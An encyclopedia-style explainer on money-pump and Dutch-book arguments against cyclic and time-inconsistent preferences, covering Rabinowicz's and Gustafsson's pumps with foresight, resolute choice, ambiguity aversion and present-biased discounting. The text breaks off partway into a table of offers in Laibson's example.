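# Exploitability or prudential harm: how to judge intransitive and time-inconsistent preferences

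## Two tests for incoherent preferences

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, given what they want and believe. An agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Most of the theory assumes that an agent's preferences are coherent, and decision theorists have long argued about what goes wrong when they aren't.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and owns A. A trader offers it C in return for A and 1 unit of money. The agent prefers C to A, so it pays. The trader then offers B for C at the same price, and the agent pays again, since it prefers B to C. Finally, the trader offers A for B at the same price. The agent pays a third unit and ends up with A again, but 3 units poorer, and the trader can begin another round.

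A money pump is a series of choices, each in line with the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. On one view, the preferences are defective if a money pump is possible, even if no trader exists to exploit them. On another, they are a problem only if acting on them leaves the agent worse off in situations it actually faces.

### Cycles and reversals

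Here, to prefer A to B is to have a standing tendency to choose A when choosing between the two. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gives a good reason for treating single choices only as evidence of preferences. Three choices have to happen at three different times. If each choice were itself a preference, someone defending the agent could always reply that it had changed its mind in between, and nobody could establish how it ranks more than two things.

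Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Cyclic preferences break this rule, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An agent that has the first two preferences but no view about A and C breaks it more mildly, but cycles are the main kind of intransitivity in the debate.

Preferences can form a cycle without any confusion, even when each comparison looks sensible by itself. Davidson and his co-authors imagined a department head offering Mr. S. a choice of a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate because the extra prestige outweighs $500, and he prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

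Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* gives a more extreme case. Suppose an agent judges options by several criteria and prefers whichever of two options wins on more of them. With a hundred options and a hundred criteria, the agent's preferences can form a circle of all hundred options, in which each option beats the one before it on ninety-nine criteria and loses on one.

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when it will later reject the plan it now ranks best, despite learning nothing new. For example, someone may prefer 100 today to 110 tomorrow, but also prefer 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days. After 30 days, the second choice is also between 100 today and 110 tomorrow, so the person who planned to wait for the 110 takes the 100. Changing course on hearing that the payer was about to go bankrupt would not be inconsistent, because the person would have learned something new.

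Preferences can be time-inconsistent without forming a cycle. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) assumed a consumer whose ranking of spending plans is transitive on any given day, and showed that the consumer generally won't follow the plan that is best today unless they discount the future at a constant rate. The retirement saver in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) has the same problem over decades. She always plans to save, but as each opportunity to save approaches, she prefers one more small indulgence first.

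How much trouble such preferences cause depends on how the agent handles them. A naive agent wrongly expects its later choices to follow its present preferences, so it expects to wait for the 110 but then takes the 100. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly and plans around them, perhaps by paying somebody to lock the money away until day 31. It reasons by backward induction, settling the last choice first and then working back to the present. A resolute agent adopts the plan of waiting and keeps to it, even though on day 30 it would rather have the 100.

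People don't fall evenly among these theoretical types. Hey and Lotito, in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, report an experiment in which most subjects were naive or resolute, slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated. The agent in the opening story is simpler than all three types, because it treats every offer as if it were the only choice it would ever make. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this myopic choice and distinguishes it from naivety, since a naive agent makes a plan.

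### The exploitability test

Preferences fail the exploitability test if some possible series of offers would lead the agent to a sure loss. The usual test case is a money pump for preferences and a Dutch book for beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets or trades that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee it a loss. For example, someone who will pay 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it stays dry, will spend 120 and collect 100 whatever the weather.

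Rabinowicz points out that the usual case against cyclic preferences contains two separate claims. He calls them Exploitability and Irrationality:

- Exploitability: a trader can lead an agent with cyclic preferences through a series of paid exchanges back to what it had at the start, with less money.
- Irrationality: this vulnerability shows that the preferences are irrational.

Exploitability is a claim about what an agent would do, so one can check it by writing down the offers and working through them. In the opening story, the agent is exploitable only if no payment outweighs its preference for the trade. It must prefer C with 1 unit less to plain A, B with 2 units less to C with 1 unit less, and A with 3 units less to B with 2 units less. It must also prefer A to A with 3 units less, or it has lost nothing by its own standards. Gustafsson argues that a suitable payment always exists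 for a rational agent, because anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, however small. The units can be money or anything else the agent minds losing.

Irrationality is a claim about how to judge the agent, and working out which offers the agent would accept cannot settle it. One can therefore accept either claim and reject the other. Several philosophers have denied Exploitability, arguing that an agent who foresees the whole series of offers will refuse to trade. Rabinowicz accepts Exploitability because he found a money pump that works on agents with foresight, but he doubts that it proves anything about rationality. Gustafsson defends both Exploitability and Irrationality.

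Both agree that in a fair demonstration the exploiter knows no more than the agent does, since people often lose money to someone better informed without being irrational. Gustafsson's definition therefore requires a money-pump argument to show that an otherwise rational agent would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it faced.

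Because the exploitability test covers any possible situation, it doesn't matter whether anybody will ever make the offers. This is an advantage if the aim is to judge the structure of a set of preferences, since the verdict doesn't depend on whom the agent deals with. It is also the feature that critics find hardest to accept.

### The prudential test

Preferences fail the prudential test only when acting on them leaves the agent worse off, by a stated measure, than an available alternative would have. "Prudential test" is a descriptive label for a family of views. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig defend a position close to it. They argue that there is little evidence that incoherence is harmful, or that people would fail to learn to avoid it if it were. They add that rules of behaviour well suited to their surroundings can imply incoherence.

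As it stands, the test leaves some details unspecified, so two people who both accept it can reach opposite verdicts by filling in those details differently.

The test compares how well off the agent is with how well off it would have been under an *available* alternative. The agent in the opening story is worse off than if it had refused every offer, which it could easily have done. But if putting every preference in order would take more computation than an agent can manage, fully ordered preferences are not an available alternative, and the agent has not lost what an ideal agent would have won.

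It also matters how we measure whether someone is worse off, and that is itself disputed. Paying three units of money for nothing is a loss by almost any measure. The person who takes 100 on day 30 is harder to judge, because the choice is a mistake by the ranking they held a month earlier but right by the ranking they hold on the day. Strotz compared a person's successive selves to brothers who control a family estate one after another, each with his own favourites, and found no obvious way to say whose wishes should count.

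The loss also depends on the environment, meaning the choices, prices and other agents that the agent meets. If the trader offers C for A and then makes no more offers, the agent has paid 1 unit for something that it prefers, even after the payment, to what it had. If no trader ever comes, the agent keeps A and loses nothing. Its preferences are the same in all these cases, but only the full set of three offers in the right order produces the loss.

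Preferences can harm a person even when nobody tricks him or profits from him. In the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000. Each step up adds too little electric current for him to feel the difference, and earns him $10,000. He can never permanently go back down. Every week he prefers one more step. If he follows that preference each time, he ends with $10 million and in excruciating pain, and he would rather be at 0 with no money. The verdict that his preferences harm him still depends on a judgement about which outcomes are unacceptable, and the encyclopedia entry notes that the notion of an unacceptable outcome needs explaining.

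### Where the tests agree and disagree

Together, the two tests give four cases. Whether an agent is harmed depends on the measure and environment chosen, so the examples in the table hold only for those described.

| | Harmed | Never harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploitable** | The agent in the opening story, when the trader makes all three offers | The same agent in a place where nobody makes them |
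| **Not exploitable** | An agent that cares very little about its future, never changes its plans, and grows old in poverty | A resolute agent that picks one option from its cycle and keeps to it |

The tests agree about the agent that loses its 3 units and about the resolute agent that loses nothing. They disagree about the agent that could lose but never does, and the agent that does badly even though no trader could exploit it. Later sections give the arguments and evidence for each cell.

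The poor old agent differs from the others because its preferences may not be incoherent at all. Suppose it values a reward at half as much for every year of delay. It then prefers 100 now to 150 next year, and 100 in ten years to 150 in eleven. Its preferences never reverse, so a trader has no reversal to exploit. Yet it spends everything early. This harms it badly if all years of its life count equally, but it is exactly what the agent should do if only its present preferences count. Whether any agent belongs in this cell therefore depends on how we measure harm, and somebody who cares about harm can't treat passing the exploitability test as proof that an agent's preferences are harmless.

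The resolute agent comes from Rabinowicz, who takes the idea of resolute choice from the philosopher Edward McClennen. From a cycle we know what the agent would choose from each pair, but not what it would choose from all the options at once: A, C with 1 unit less, B with 2 units less, and A with 3 units less. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still make a reasonable choice from the whole set. It won't pick A with 3 units less, since plain A is also available. Suppose it picks B with 2 units less. A resolute agent then makes two trades and refuses the last, although at the outset it would have preferred A with 3 units less to B with 2 units less. It has spent 2 units, but on an option it chose after considering all four.

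This escape fails if the cycle is vicious, meaning that no option in the set is worth choosing over the rest, because the agent then has no plan to be resolute about. But the benign case is enough to show that exploitability depends on more than an agent's preferences. The resolute agent and the agent that loses its money can start with the same preferences and differ only in how they turn them into choices.

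### Origins

The sure-loss argument was first applied to beliefs. In his essay *Truth and Probability* (1926), Frank Ramsey argued that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability would accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti reached the same conclusion independently. Davidson and colleagues applied the argument to preferences in 1955, using an example they credited to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A department head charges Mr. S. $25 for each move to a job he likes better and, after selling him the full professorship, offers him the assistant professorship again. This money pump was their second argument. Their first was that a rational choice is one to which the agent prefers no alternative, and that Mr. S. has no such choice available. That objection would hold even if nobody took any money from him. Strotz, in a paper on changing plans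 from the same year, was less critical. He described spendthrifts who fail to notice that they will abandon their plans, people who bind themselves in advance, and people who choose only plans they will carry out. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in having preferences that conflict over time, provided that one takes the conflict into account.

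## Testing whether an agent with cyclic preferences can be made to lose money

The agent in the opening story loses its 3 units because it considers only the offer in front of it. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who sees where the offers lead "need not act as if he wore blinders" (quoted in Rabinowicz). Such a person can refuse one of the offers and stop the pump.

This objection is serious because in a fair demonstration the agent knows all the offers in advance. If the money pump works only on agents who ignore later offers, their losses may be due to short-sightedness rather than cyclic preferences. The strongest pump must therefore work on an agent that takes later offers into account when it chooses.

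### How foresight stops the standard pump

A money pump requires only one payment, so suppose the first two trades are free and the last costs a small sum. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A− is A minus that sum, which is small enough that the agent also prefers A− to B. It prefers A to A− because it would rather keep its money, and it prefers C to A− because it prefers C even to A.

The agent starts with A. It knows that the trader will offer C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, and will leave for good at the first refusal. A sophisticated agent settles the last choice first:

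1. At the third offer it would hold B and could have A−. It prefers A−, so it would accept.
2. At the second offer it would hold C. Accepting B would lead on to A−, while refusing would leave it with C. It prefers C, so it would refuse.
3. At the first offer it holds A. Accepting leads to C and refusing leaves it with A. It prefers C, so it accepts.

The agent makes one trade, stops at C and pays nothing. If it preferred A− to C, it would expect a first trade to lead all the way round to A−, so it would refuse the first offer and keep A. Rabinowicz shows that foresight protects the agent in this way for any number of options in the cycle and any number of planned rounds. The agent can guarantee that it keeps A by refusing the first offer, so it trades only if it correctly expects to end up with something it prefers to A.

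To beat foresight, then, the exploiter has to take away that guarantee.

### A trader who repeats refused offers

Rabinowicz had himself argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump. In the autumn of 1997 he found a version that it doesn't stop. The trader makes exactly three offers, and whenever the agent refuses one, the trader makes the same offer again at the next stage. What the agent ends up with depends only on how many times it accepts:

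| Offers accepted | Final holding |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C |
| Two | B |
| Three | A− |

The agent prefers each holding in the table to the one above it, so at the last stage it will accept the offer whatever it holds. At the second stage it knows this, and it accepts because doing so means one more trade in total. At the first stage it expects to accept both later offers. If it refuses the first offer, it will make two trades and end with B. If it accepts, it will make three trades and end with A−. It prefers A− to B, so it accepts all three offers and pays for something it had at the start. Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with a cycle of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the payment never reverses a preference, however many payments the agent has already made.

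The weak point of the backward induction argument is that it requires the agent to predict that it would choose rationally even after making a mistake. If accepting every offer is rational, then refusing the first offer is such a mistake. Ken Binmore and other game theorists have asked why an agent that has just chosen irrationally should expect to choose rationally from then on.

An example in *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how serious this doubt is. Suppose the agent expects to blunder and end up with C if it accepts the first offer, but to choose sensibly and end up with B if it refuses. It prefers B to C, so it refuses and keeps its money. These expectations are consistent with each other. If refusing is rational, the agent would blunder only after an irrational move, which is when one might expect blunders.

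Rabinowicz replied that in a short pump, an agent firmly committed to backward induction could dismiss an earlier slip as an isolated mistake. But Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that this reply helps only with agents who are already firmly confident in themselves. One slip is enough to shake some people's confidence.

### A trader who asks for the money first

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid the problem by reversing the order of the offers. The agent again starts with A and knows all the offers in advance, but this time accepting an offer ends the trading, and refusing it brings the next one.

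| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a small sum and keep A | It ends with A− | The trader offers B |
| B in exchange for A | It ends with B | The trader offers C |
| C in exchange for A | It ends with C | It ends with A |

The agent accepts the first offer, although paying money for nothing looks absurd, because of what it would do if it refused. If the trader got to the last offer, C, the agent would take it, because it prefers C to A. So when the trader offers B, the agent is really choosing between B and C, and it would take B. The first choice is therefore between A− and B. The agent prefers A−, so it pays, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

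Every choice that the agent makes or expects to make in this reasoning ends the problem. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such problems BI-terminating, where BI stands for backward induction. In such a problem the agent need not trust itself after a mistake. It has to choose rationally, and expect itself to choose rationally, only at points it can reach without one. The proof supposes that refusing to pay is rational and derives a contradiction:

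1. If refusing to pay is rational, the agent reaches the offer of B without a mistake. It therefore still chooses rationally there.
2. Suppose that refusing B would be rational too. Then the agent would also reach the offer of C without a mistake, and would take C. It would know this when deciding about B. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B can't be rational after all.
3. The agent would therefore take B. It knows this when deciding whether to pay, and it prefers A− to B. So refusing to pay isn't rational, which contradicts the supposition.

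The same proof fails if the trader repeats refused offers. In that case, we can show that if refusing the first offer is rational, it leads to B. To get a contradiction, we would also have to show that accepting leads to A−. But if refusing is rational, accepting may be a mistake, and we can't infer what the agent would do after a mistake.

The pump works for longer cycles, since the trader can add one offer for each extra option. The trader can also use it to take a large sum at once. Suppose that, however much the agent has already spent, it would pay 1 cent more to have C instead of A, B instead of C, or A instead of B. The trader first offers to leave the agent with A in return for $1,000,000.02. If the agent refuses, the next offer is B at a total cost of $1,000,000.01, then C at $1,000,000.00, then A at $999,999.99, and so on down to C for 1 cent. The agent prefers each offer to the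 one that would follow, so it accepts the first and pays over a million dollars.

One might object that the agent never had the option of keeping A, because it couldn't make itself refuse B and C later. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that paying is a sensible first move for such an agent. But the agent can't count on itself to keep A because its preferences are cyclic, and the pump was built to test those preferences.

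### A pump that needs no predictions

Dougherty avoids backward induction. Suppose Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, and has a pint of each. A trader will offer her strawberry in exchange for vanilla and a small payment, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. The trader will make each offer whether or not she accepts the others. If she accepts all three, she ends up with a pint of each flavour and less money.

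Jones can decide about the first trade without predicting anything, because accepting it is better for her whatever she does later:

| What Jones does later | If she accepts the first trade | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both other trades | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Accepts only chocolate for strawberry | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
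| Accepts only vanilla for chocolate | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
| Refuses both | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, accepting gives her a pint of strawberry instead of a pint of vanilla and the money she would have paid, and she prefers the strawberry. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning. It also supports accepting the other two trades.

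Because the pump does without predictions, it works on fewer agents. The options have to come in separate units, which rules out choices between careers or places to live. Jones must also rank the flavours in the same way however much of each she has. Someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but not once she owns two is safe from the pump. Finally, Jones's choices must not influence one another. If accepting the first trade would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right, and refuse the first trade.

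Dougherty thinks independence holds if Jones's preferences stay the same and she bases her choices only on them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt this, because an early choice might still damage her later rationality. The pump in which the exploiter asks for the money first is therefore the better general test, although Dougherty's is useful for agents that choose among goods in units and don't look ahead.

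Another approach tries to show that cyclic preferences are faulty at a single moment, rather than over a series of trades. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that this does not help, because critics can adapt the standard objections to the timeless version.

### Keeping to a plan

A resolute agent can avoid losing money even in the 2020 pump. It plans at the start to keep A by refusing all three offers, and then carries out the plan. McClennen recommended this policy. But when the trader offers C, the agent prefers C to A, so a defender of resolute choice has to explain how the agent manages to refuse.

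McClennen gave several explanations over the years and admitted that none fully satisfied him. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six explanations in the literature and rejects them all as defences of cyclic preferences. His replies mostly concern whether the agent is rational. The last column shows whether the agent pays the trader, which is a separate question.

| How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's reply | Does it pay? |
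|---|---|---|
| It acts against its present preference | Acting against what one prefers, all things considered, is irrational | No |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | It has then given up the cycle | No |
| It becomes unable to leave the plan | People can in fact leave their plans, and tying one's hands is an extra option that the original problem doesn't contain | No |
| A higher-order preference for steadfastness wins | That preference belongs among its ordinary preferences | No |
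| It cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake | A past decision is no reason to act once the grounds for it have gone | No |
| It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to leave | When the trader offers C, it does prefer to leave | Yes |

So resoluteness protects the agent from losing money, even if Gustafsson is right that it does not defend the agent's preferences. But it can fail in practice. If the agent finds it too burdensome to change its preferences or bind itself to a plan, it will prefer not to, and the original money pump will work again.

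Rabinowicz treats resoluteness as a form of self-control. People have it in different degrees, training can strengthen it, and it usually works better over short periods than long ones. He recommends that an agent consider only plans it expects to carry out. An agent with strong self-control can then choose from more plans, including refusing every offer, while one with little self-control will choose much as a sophisticated agent does and can be made to lose money.

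Rabinowicz (2014) argues more generally, in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, that a logically competent agent can be exploited only if it decides about the offers one at a time. If it could make a single choice covering all of them, it would never choose a package that contained a sure loss. On this view, a money pump gives an agent reason to avoid cyclic preferences if it is going to make its decisions separately.

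His earlier example of a married couple with shared property shows that two people can lose money because they decide separately. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, while the husband prefers C to B. Neither has cyclic preferences. But a trader can sell the wife B for A, sell the husband C for B, and then sell the wife A for C, taking a payment each time. The couple loses money even though both can see what is happening.

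### An agent that checks where each choice could lead

Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, defends a policy called self-regulation. The agent asks what it would pick if it could choose directly among all the possible outcomes. Where it can, it then avoids any move that might lead through permissible choices to an outcome it would not have picked.

To apply the policy, an agent with cyclic preferences needs some way of choosing from the whole set. One rule removes an option if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. In the 2020 pump, this removes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only option that A− beats. A, B and C remain, so a self-regulating agent refuses to pay at the start.

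Gustafsson's main reply, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, is that the proof by contradiction still applies. Refusing to pay was irrational because the agent would go on to take B, even though it prefers A− to B. Ahmed answers that self-regulating agents still escape exploitation. Gustafsson sets this aside because he is asking whether cyclic preferences are irrational. But Ahmed's answer succeeds if the question is whether the agent would lose money, and exploiting the agent would then require a better money pump.

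John Cantwell proposed a money pump in which the agent first picks one of three branches. The branches end in choices between A− and B, between B− and C, and between C− and A, where the minus sign marks a payment. The agent prefers the option with the payment in each choice, so it always pays for something it could have had for free on another branch. But if it started with A and ends with C−, it may have an outcome it prefers to A, and the trader has given up C. Ahmed objected that this isn't exploitation, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz agree.

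In Gustafsson's own solution, the agent starts with a gamble that gives it A, B or C with equal probability. It can pay a small sum now to keep the gamble and receive no further offers. If it refuses, the trader waits for the result and then offers a trade at twice the price. A double minus sign marks an option held after paying twice the small sum.

| Result of the gamble | If the agent pays now | If it waits and then trades |
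|---|---|---|
| A | A− | C−− |
| B | B− | A−− |
| C | C− | B−− |

The agent will accept the later trade whatever the result, because it prefers C−− to A, A−− to B and B−− to C. Waiting therefore gives it an equal chance of A, B and C minus two payments, while paying now gives it the same chances minus only one. So it pays now, for a gamble it could have kept for free. Self-regulation does not prevent this. The agent would not have picked either of these gambles from the full set, since the original is better than both, but it expects its later choices to put the original out of reach.

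This pump requires slightly stronger assumptions about the agent than the others do. The agent's preferences must still hold after two payments, and it must prefer the cheaper of two gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

### Judging a choice only by what lies ahead

All the sequential pumps above assume that the agent looks only forward. When it chooses between A and C, it ignores the offers it has already refused. Decision theorists call this assumption decision-tree separability, which means that how good an option is at a given point doesn't depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach.

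An agent might reject the assumption by describing its options more fully. It may prefer A− to B in general, but prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A". It then refuses to pay in the 2020 pump, even though its general preferences suggest that it would. The forum discussion *A confusion about preference orderings* also says that the pump works only if past trades don't affect whether the agent now wants the slightly worse option. Another forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, adds that an agent could pursue goals in the world while caring about whole histories, not just where it ends up. Pumps support much less interesting conclusions about such an agent.

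In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that if any difference in history may count as a difference between outcomes, no series of choices could show that an agent's preferences are cyclic. He therefore counts two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks rationality requires indifference to having been pumped, as such, because the lost chance of keeping A for free is a sunk cost, which a rational agent ignores.

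Sometimes a fuller description of the outcomes is plainly right. In Mark Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. If the coin favours Abigail, the mother then prefers to give Abigail the treat, and that preference depends on a part of the decision tree she has already passed. Gustafsson's explanation is that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets it fairly" and "Abigail gets it unfairly" were different outcomes from the start.

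John Broome describes a similar case in which an apparent cycle disappears. A man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. But he would feel like a coward if he stayed at home instead of mountaineering, though not if he stayed at home instead of visiting Rome. These are two different options, so a trader who offers him "home" at the end of a series of trades may not be offering what he gave up at the start.

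An exploiter doesn't need to settle which differences a rational agent may care about, because a money pump has to work on the preferences the agent actually has. If the agent cares about its past trades, for good reasons or bad, it will choose accordingly. It may even value going round the cycle, in which case it has bought something with its money.

### Payments small enough to accept

An agent could prefer C to A and still refuse to pay anything for the exchange. Gustafsson argues that a small enough payment always exists, but this argument may fail if the agent cares only about things that come in indivisible units. For example, the smallest coin is a cent, and a cent may be more than the agent is willing to pay.

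If the agent won't pay a cent to swap B for A, *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes asking it to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing a cent, or a one-in-a-million risk if that is still too much. The trader will seldom collect anything but risks nothing. This weakens the result, because the agent now faces a possible loss with no possible gain, instead of a certain loss.

The argument doesn't cover an agent whose preference only breaks exact ties. Such an agent takes C over A when they cost the same, but won't accept any risk of loss, however small, to get C. It therefore won't pay anything to trade A for C, and the money pump fails. The agent has a preference by the usual definition, because it reliably chooses C from the pair. The only way to rule out this agent is to insist that satisfying a real preference must be worth something to the agent who has it.

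Small payments also don't have to add up to a large loss. Dougherty notes that an agent free to name its price could pay $1 on the first round of a repeated pump, 50 cents on the second, 25 cents on the third, and so on. It would keep paying forever but never lose more than $2 in total. To ruin it, the exploiter has to hold the price steady, and the agent has to still prefer trading at that price even when it is nearly broke.

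A trader exploiting an agent may sometimes have to pay it as well as charge it. Rabinowicz describes an agent that is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but prefers A to C. The trader can give the agent a small reward for swapping A for B and another for swapping B for C, then charge it for swapping C back to A. If the charge is larger than the two rewards together, the trader makes a profit. The agent can lose money this way even though its strict preferences don't form a cycle, but only if it doesn't look ahead.

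### Agents averse to ambiguity

The method of asking for money first also works on some agents whose preferences are transitive. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, apply it to agents that care how clear their evidence is. Suppose there are two urns of red and black balls. The agent knows that half the balls in the first are red but knows nothing about the mix in the second. Somebody will draw one ball from each. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from the first urn is red to one that pays $100 if the ball from the second is red. It also prefers the first urn when the tickets pay on black.

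Now suppose the agent will learn whether the two balls match in colour, though not what the colours are. If they match, "known red" and "unknown red" pay in exactly the same cases, so the agent no longer has any reason to prefer one to the other. If they don't match, there are two possibilities:

- The agent likes "unknown red" at least as much as "known red". Then its original preference for "known red" disappears whichever news it gets.
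- The agent still prefers "known red". But when the colours differ, "known red" pays exactly when "unknown black" does, and "unknown red" pays exactly when "known black" does. So it must now prefer "unknown black" to "known black". Its original preference for "known black" therefore disappears whichever news it gets.

Either way, the agent has a preference that it knows it will lose, whatever it learns. Suppose it prefers "known red" and starts with that ticket, less a small sum. The trader offers to leave it alone for a second small sum. If the agent refuses, it will hear whether the balls match, and the trader will then offer to swap its ticket for "unknown red". By then the agent will like "unknown red" at least as much as a full "known red" ticket, and therefore more than its reduced ticket, so it will accept. But at the start it prefers "known red" less two small sums to "unknown red",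 so it pays the trader to prevent the swap. It could have kept its ticket without paying by refusing both offers.

Teddy Seidenfeld proved a related result in 1988, but he assumed a strong form of backward induction, in which the agent expects to choose rationally everywhere in the decision tree. Elga and Gustafsson assume only that the agent chooses rationally at points it can reach without an irrational choice, and that it knows this. If refusing to pay were rational, the agent would reach the later offer without a mistake and would take "unknown red". It can foresee this and prefers paying to that outcome, so refusing isn't rational. The argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do after a mistake.

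They also build a version for agents that don't predict their later choices. The agent starts with "unknown red" plus a small bonus, trades this for "known red" minus a small sum, learns whether the balls match, and then swaps back to "unknown red" without the bonus.

Both versions assume that the agent can rank any two tickets, that its rankings are transitive before and after the news, and that it ignores what a ticket would have paid in cases the news has ruled out. They also assume that it would pay something to avoid ambiguity. An agent that uses ambiguity only to break ties avoids exploitation for the same reason that a tie-breaking agent avoids the money pumps against cyclic preferences.

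### A checklist for building a pump

To find out whether a particular agent can be pumped, check the following:

- **Knowledge of the offers.** Tell the agent the whole list in advance, including what follows each refusal, and make sure it believes you. The philosopher R. A. Briggs suggests that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects, not which of them knows more.
- **No binding plan.** Ask the agent at the start what it intends to do at every offer, then make the offers one at a time. If it keeps to a plan of refusing even when it would now rather accept, the pump fails.
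- **Steady preferences that look only ahead.** Check that the agent ranks A, B and C in the same way after it has refused an offer as before, and that the A it would pay to keep is the same to it as the A it could have had for free.
- **Small enough payments.** Find a price that the agent will pay at each step where the pump needs one, and check that it will still pay after earlier payments. If it refuses every price, try a small chance of a payment.
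- **A persistent exploiter.** Make sure that one refusal doesn't let the agent go home with what it had. In the 2020 pump the trader never has to hand over B or C, but the agent pays only if it believes that the trader has them and would offer them next.

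## Testing whether an agent with time-inconsistent preferences can be made to lose money

Money pumps against cyclic preferences work only if the agent ranks its options the same way throughout the series of offers. Time-inconsistent preferences need a different pump because the ranking changes. An exploiter can try to sell the agent one plan today and another after its ranking changes, making a profit both times. Whether this succeeds depends on what the agent expects itself to do later and whether it can get a better price from someone else.

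### How discounting makes preferences reverse

Economists describe an agent's attitude to time with a discount function, which gives each future reward a weight according to its delay. Let c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on be the amounts that the agent consumes on each day, and let u(c) be the value it gets from consuming c. Under geometric discounting, also known as exponential discounting, the agent on day 1 values a stream of consumption at

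u(c₁) + δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …

where δ is at most 1. Each extra day of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a second factor, β, which is less than 1 and applies to everything except the current day:

u(c₁) + β[δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …]

Economists call this extra weight on the current day present bias. The agent applies the same formula every day, so β never reduces the value of a reward available that day. This explains the earlier reversal between 100 and 110. Suppose β is ½, δ is 1, and the agent values money at its face amount. Then 110 tomorrow is worth 55 now, less than 100 today. When the choice is still 30 days away, the 100 is worth 50 and the 110 is worth 55, so the agent plans to wait. Hyperbolic discounting, which puts a weight of 1/(1 + kt) on a reward t days away, can produce the same reversal.

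Strotz proved that if the weight depends only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only kind that never leads to a reversal. His example is someone deciding in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. If λ(t) is the weight on a date t years away, the later year counts λ(2)/λ(1) times as much as the earlier one in 1956, and λ(1)/λ(0) times as much in 1957. The person will still choose the original plan in 1957 only if these ratios are equal. The same goes for every other pair of neighbouring years, so each weight must be the same fraction k of the weight before it. Since λ(0) is 1, this means that λ(t) = kᵗ.

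The result doesn't cover weights that depend on the calendar. Strotz might care more about drinking champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, but this causes no reversal, since it will still be his birthday when the date gets closer. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a more general rule for agents that act in separate steps and may discount differently as they age. Such an agent is time-consistent exactly when its weights on the remaining steps are always proportional to the weights it put on those steps at the start. For example, an agent that cares equally about every step up to a fixed date, and not at all about later ones, is time-consistent even though its discounting isn't geometric. An agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead is inconsistent, because its horizon moves forward with each step.

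### A lone trader and a naive agent

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, shows how a trader can exploit present bias over three days. He sets β to ½ and δ to 1, and measures the value of each day's consumption by its natural logarithm. The agent therefore has a different utility function each day:

- Day 1: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)
- Day 2: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃
- Day 3: ln c₃

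The agent is naive, so on day 1 it expects to give days 2 and 3 equal weight when day 2 comes. It owns 3 units of consumption for day 1, 2 units for day 2 and 1 unit for day 3, written (3, 2, 1). The trader can move goods from one day to another at no cost and has no competitors.

On day 1, the agent gives the present twice the weight of either later day, so the cheapest way to give it a given level of utility is a stream of the form (2k, k, k). The trader chooses k so that the agent is indifferent between this stream and what it has, which gives k² = 3/√2 and k ≈ 1.456. On day 2, the agent gives day 2 twice the weight of day 3, so the trader offers it a new division with twice as much on day 2 as on day 3.

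| Offer | Value to the agent if it refuses | Value if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
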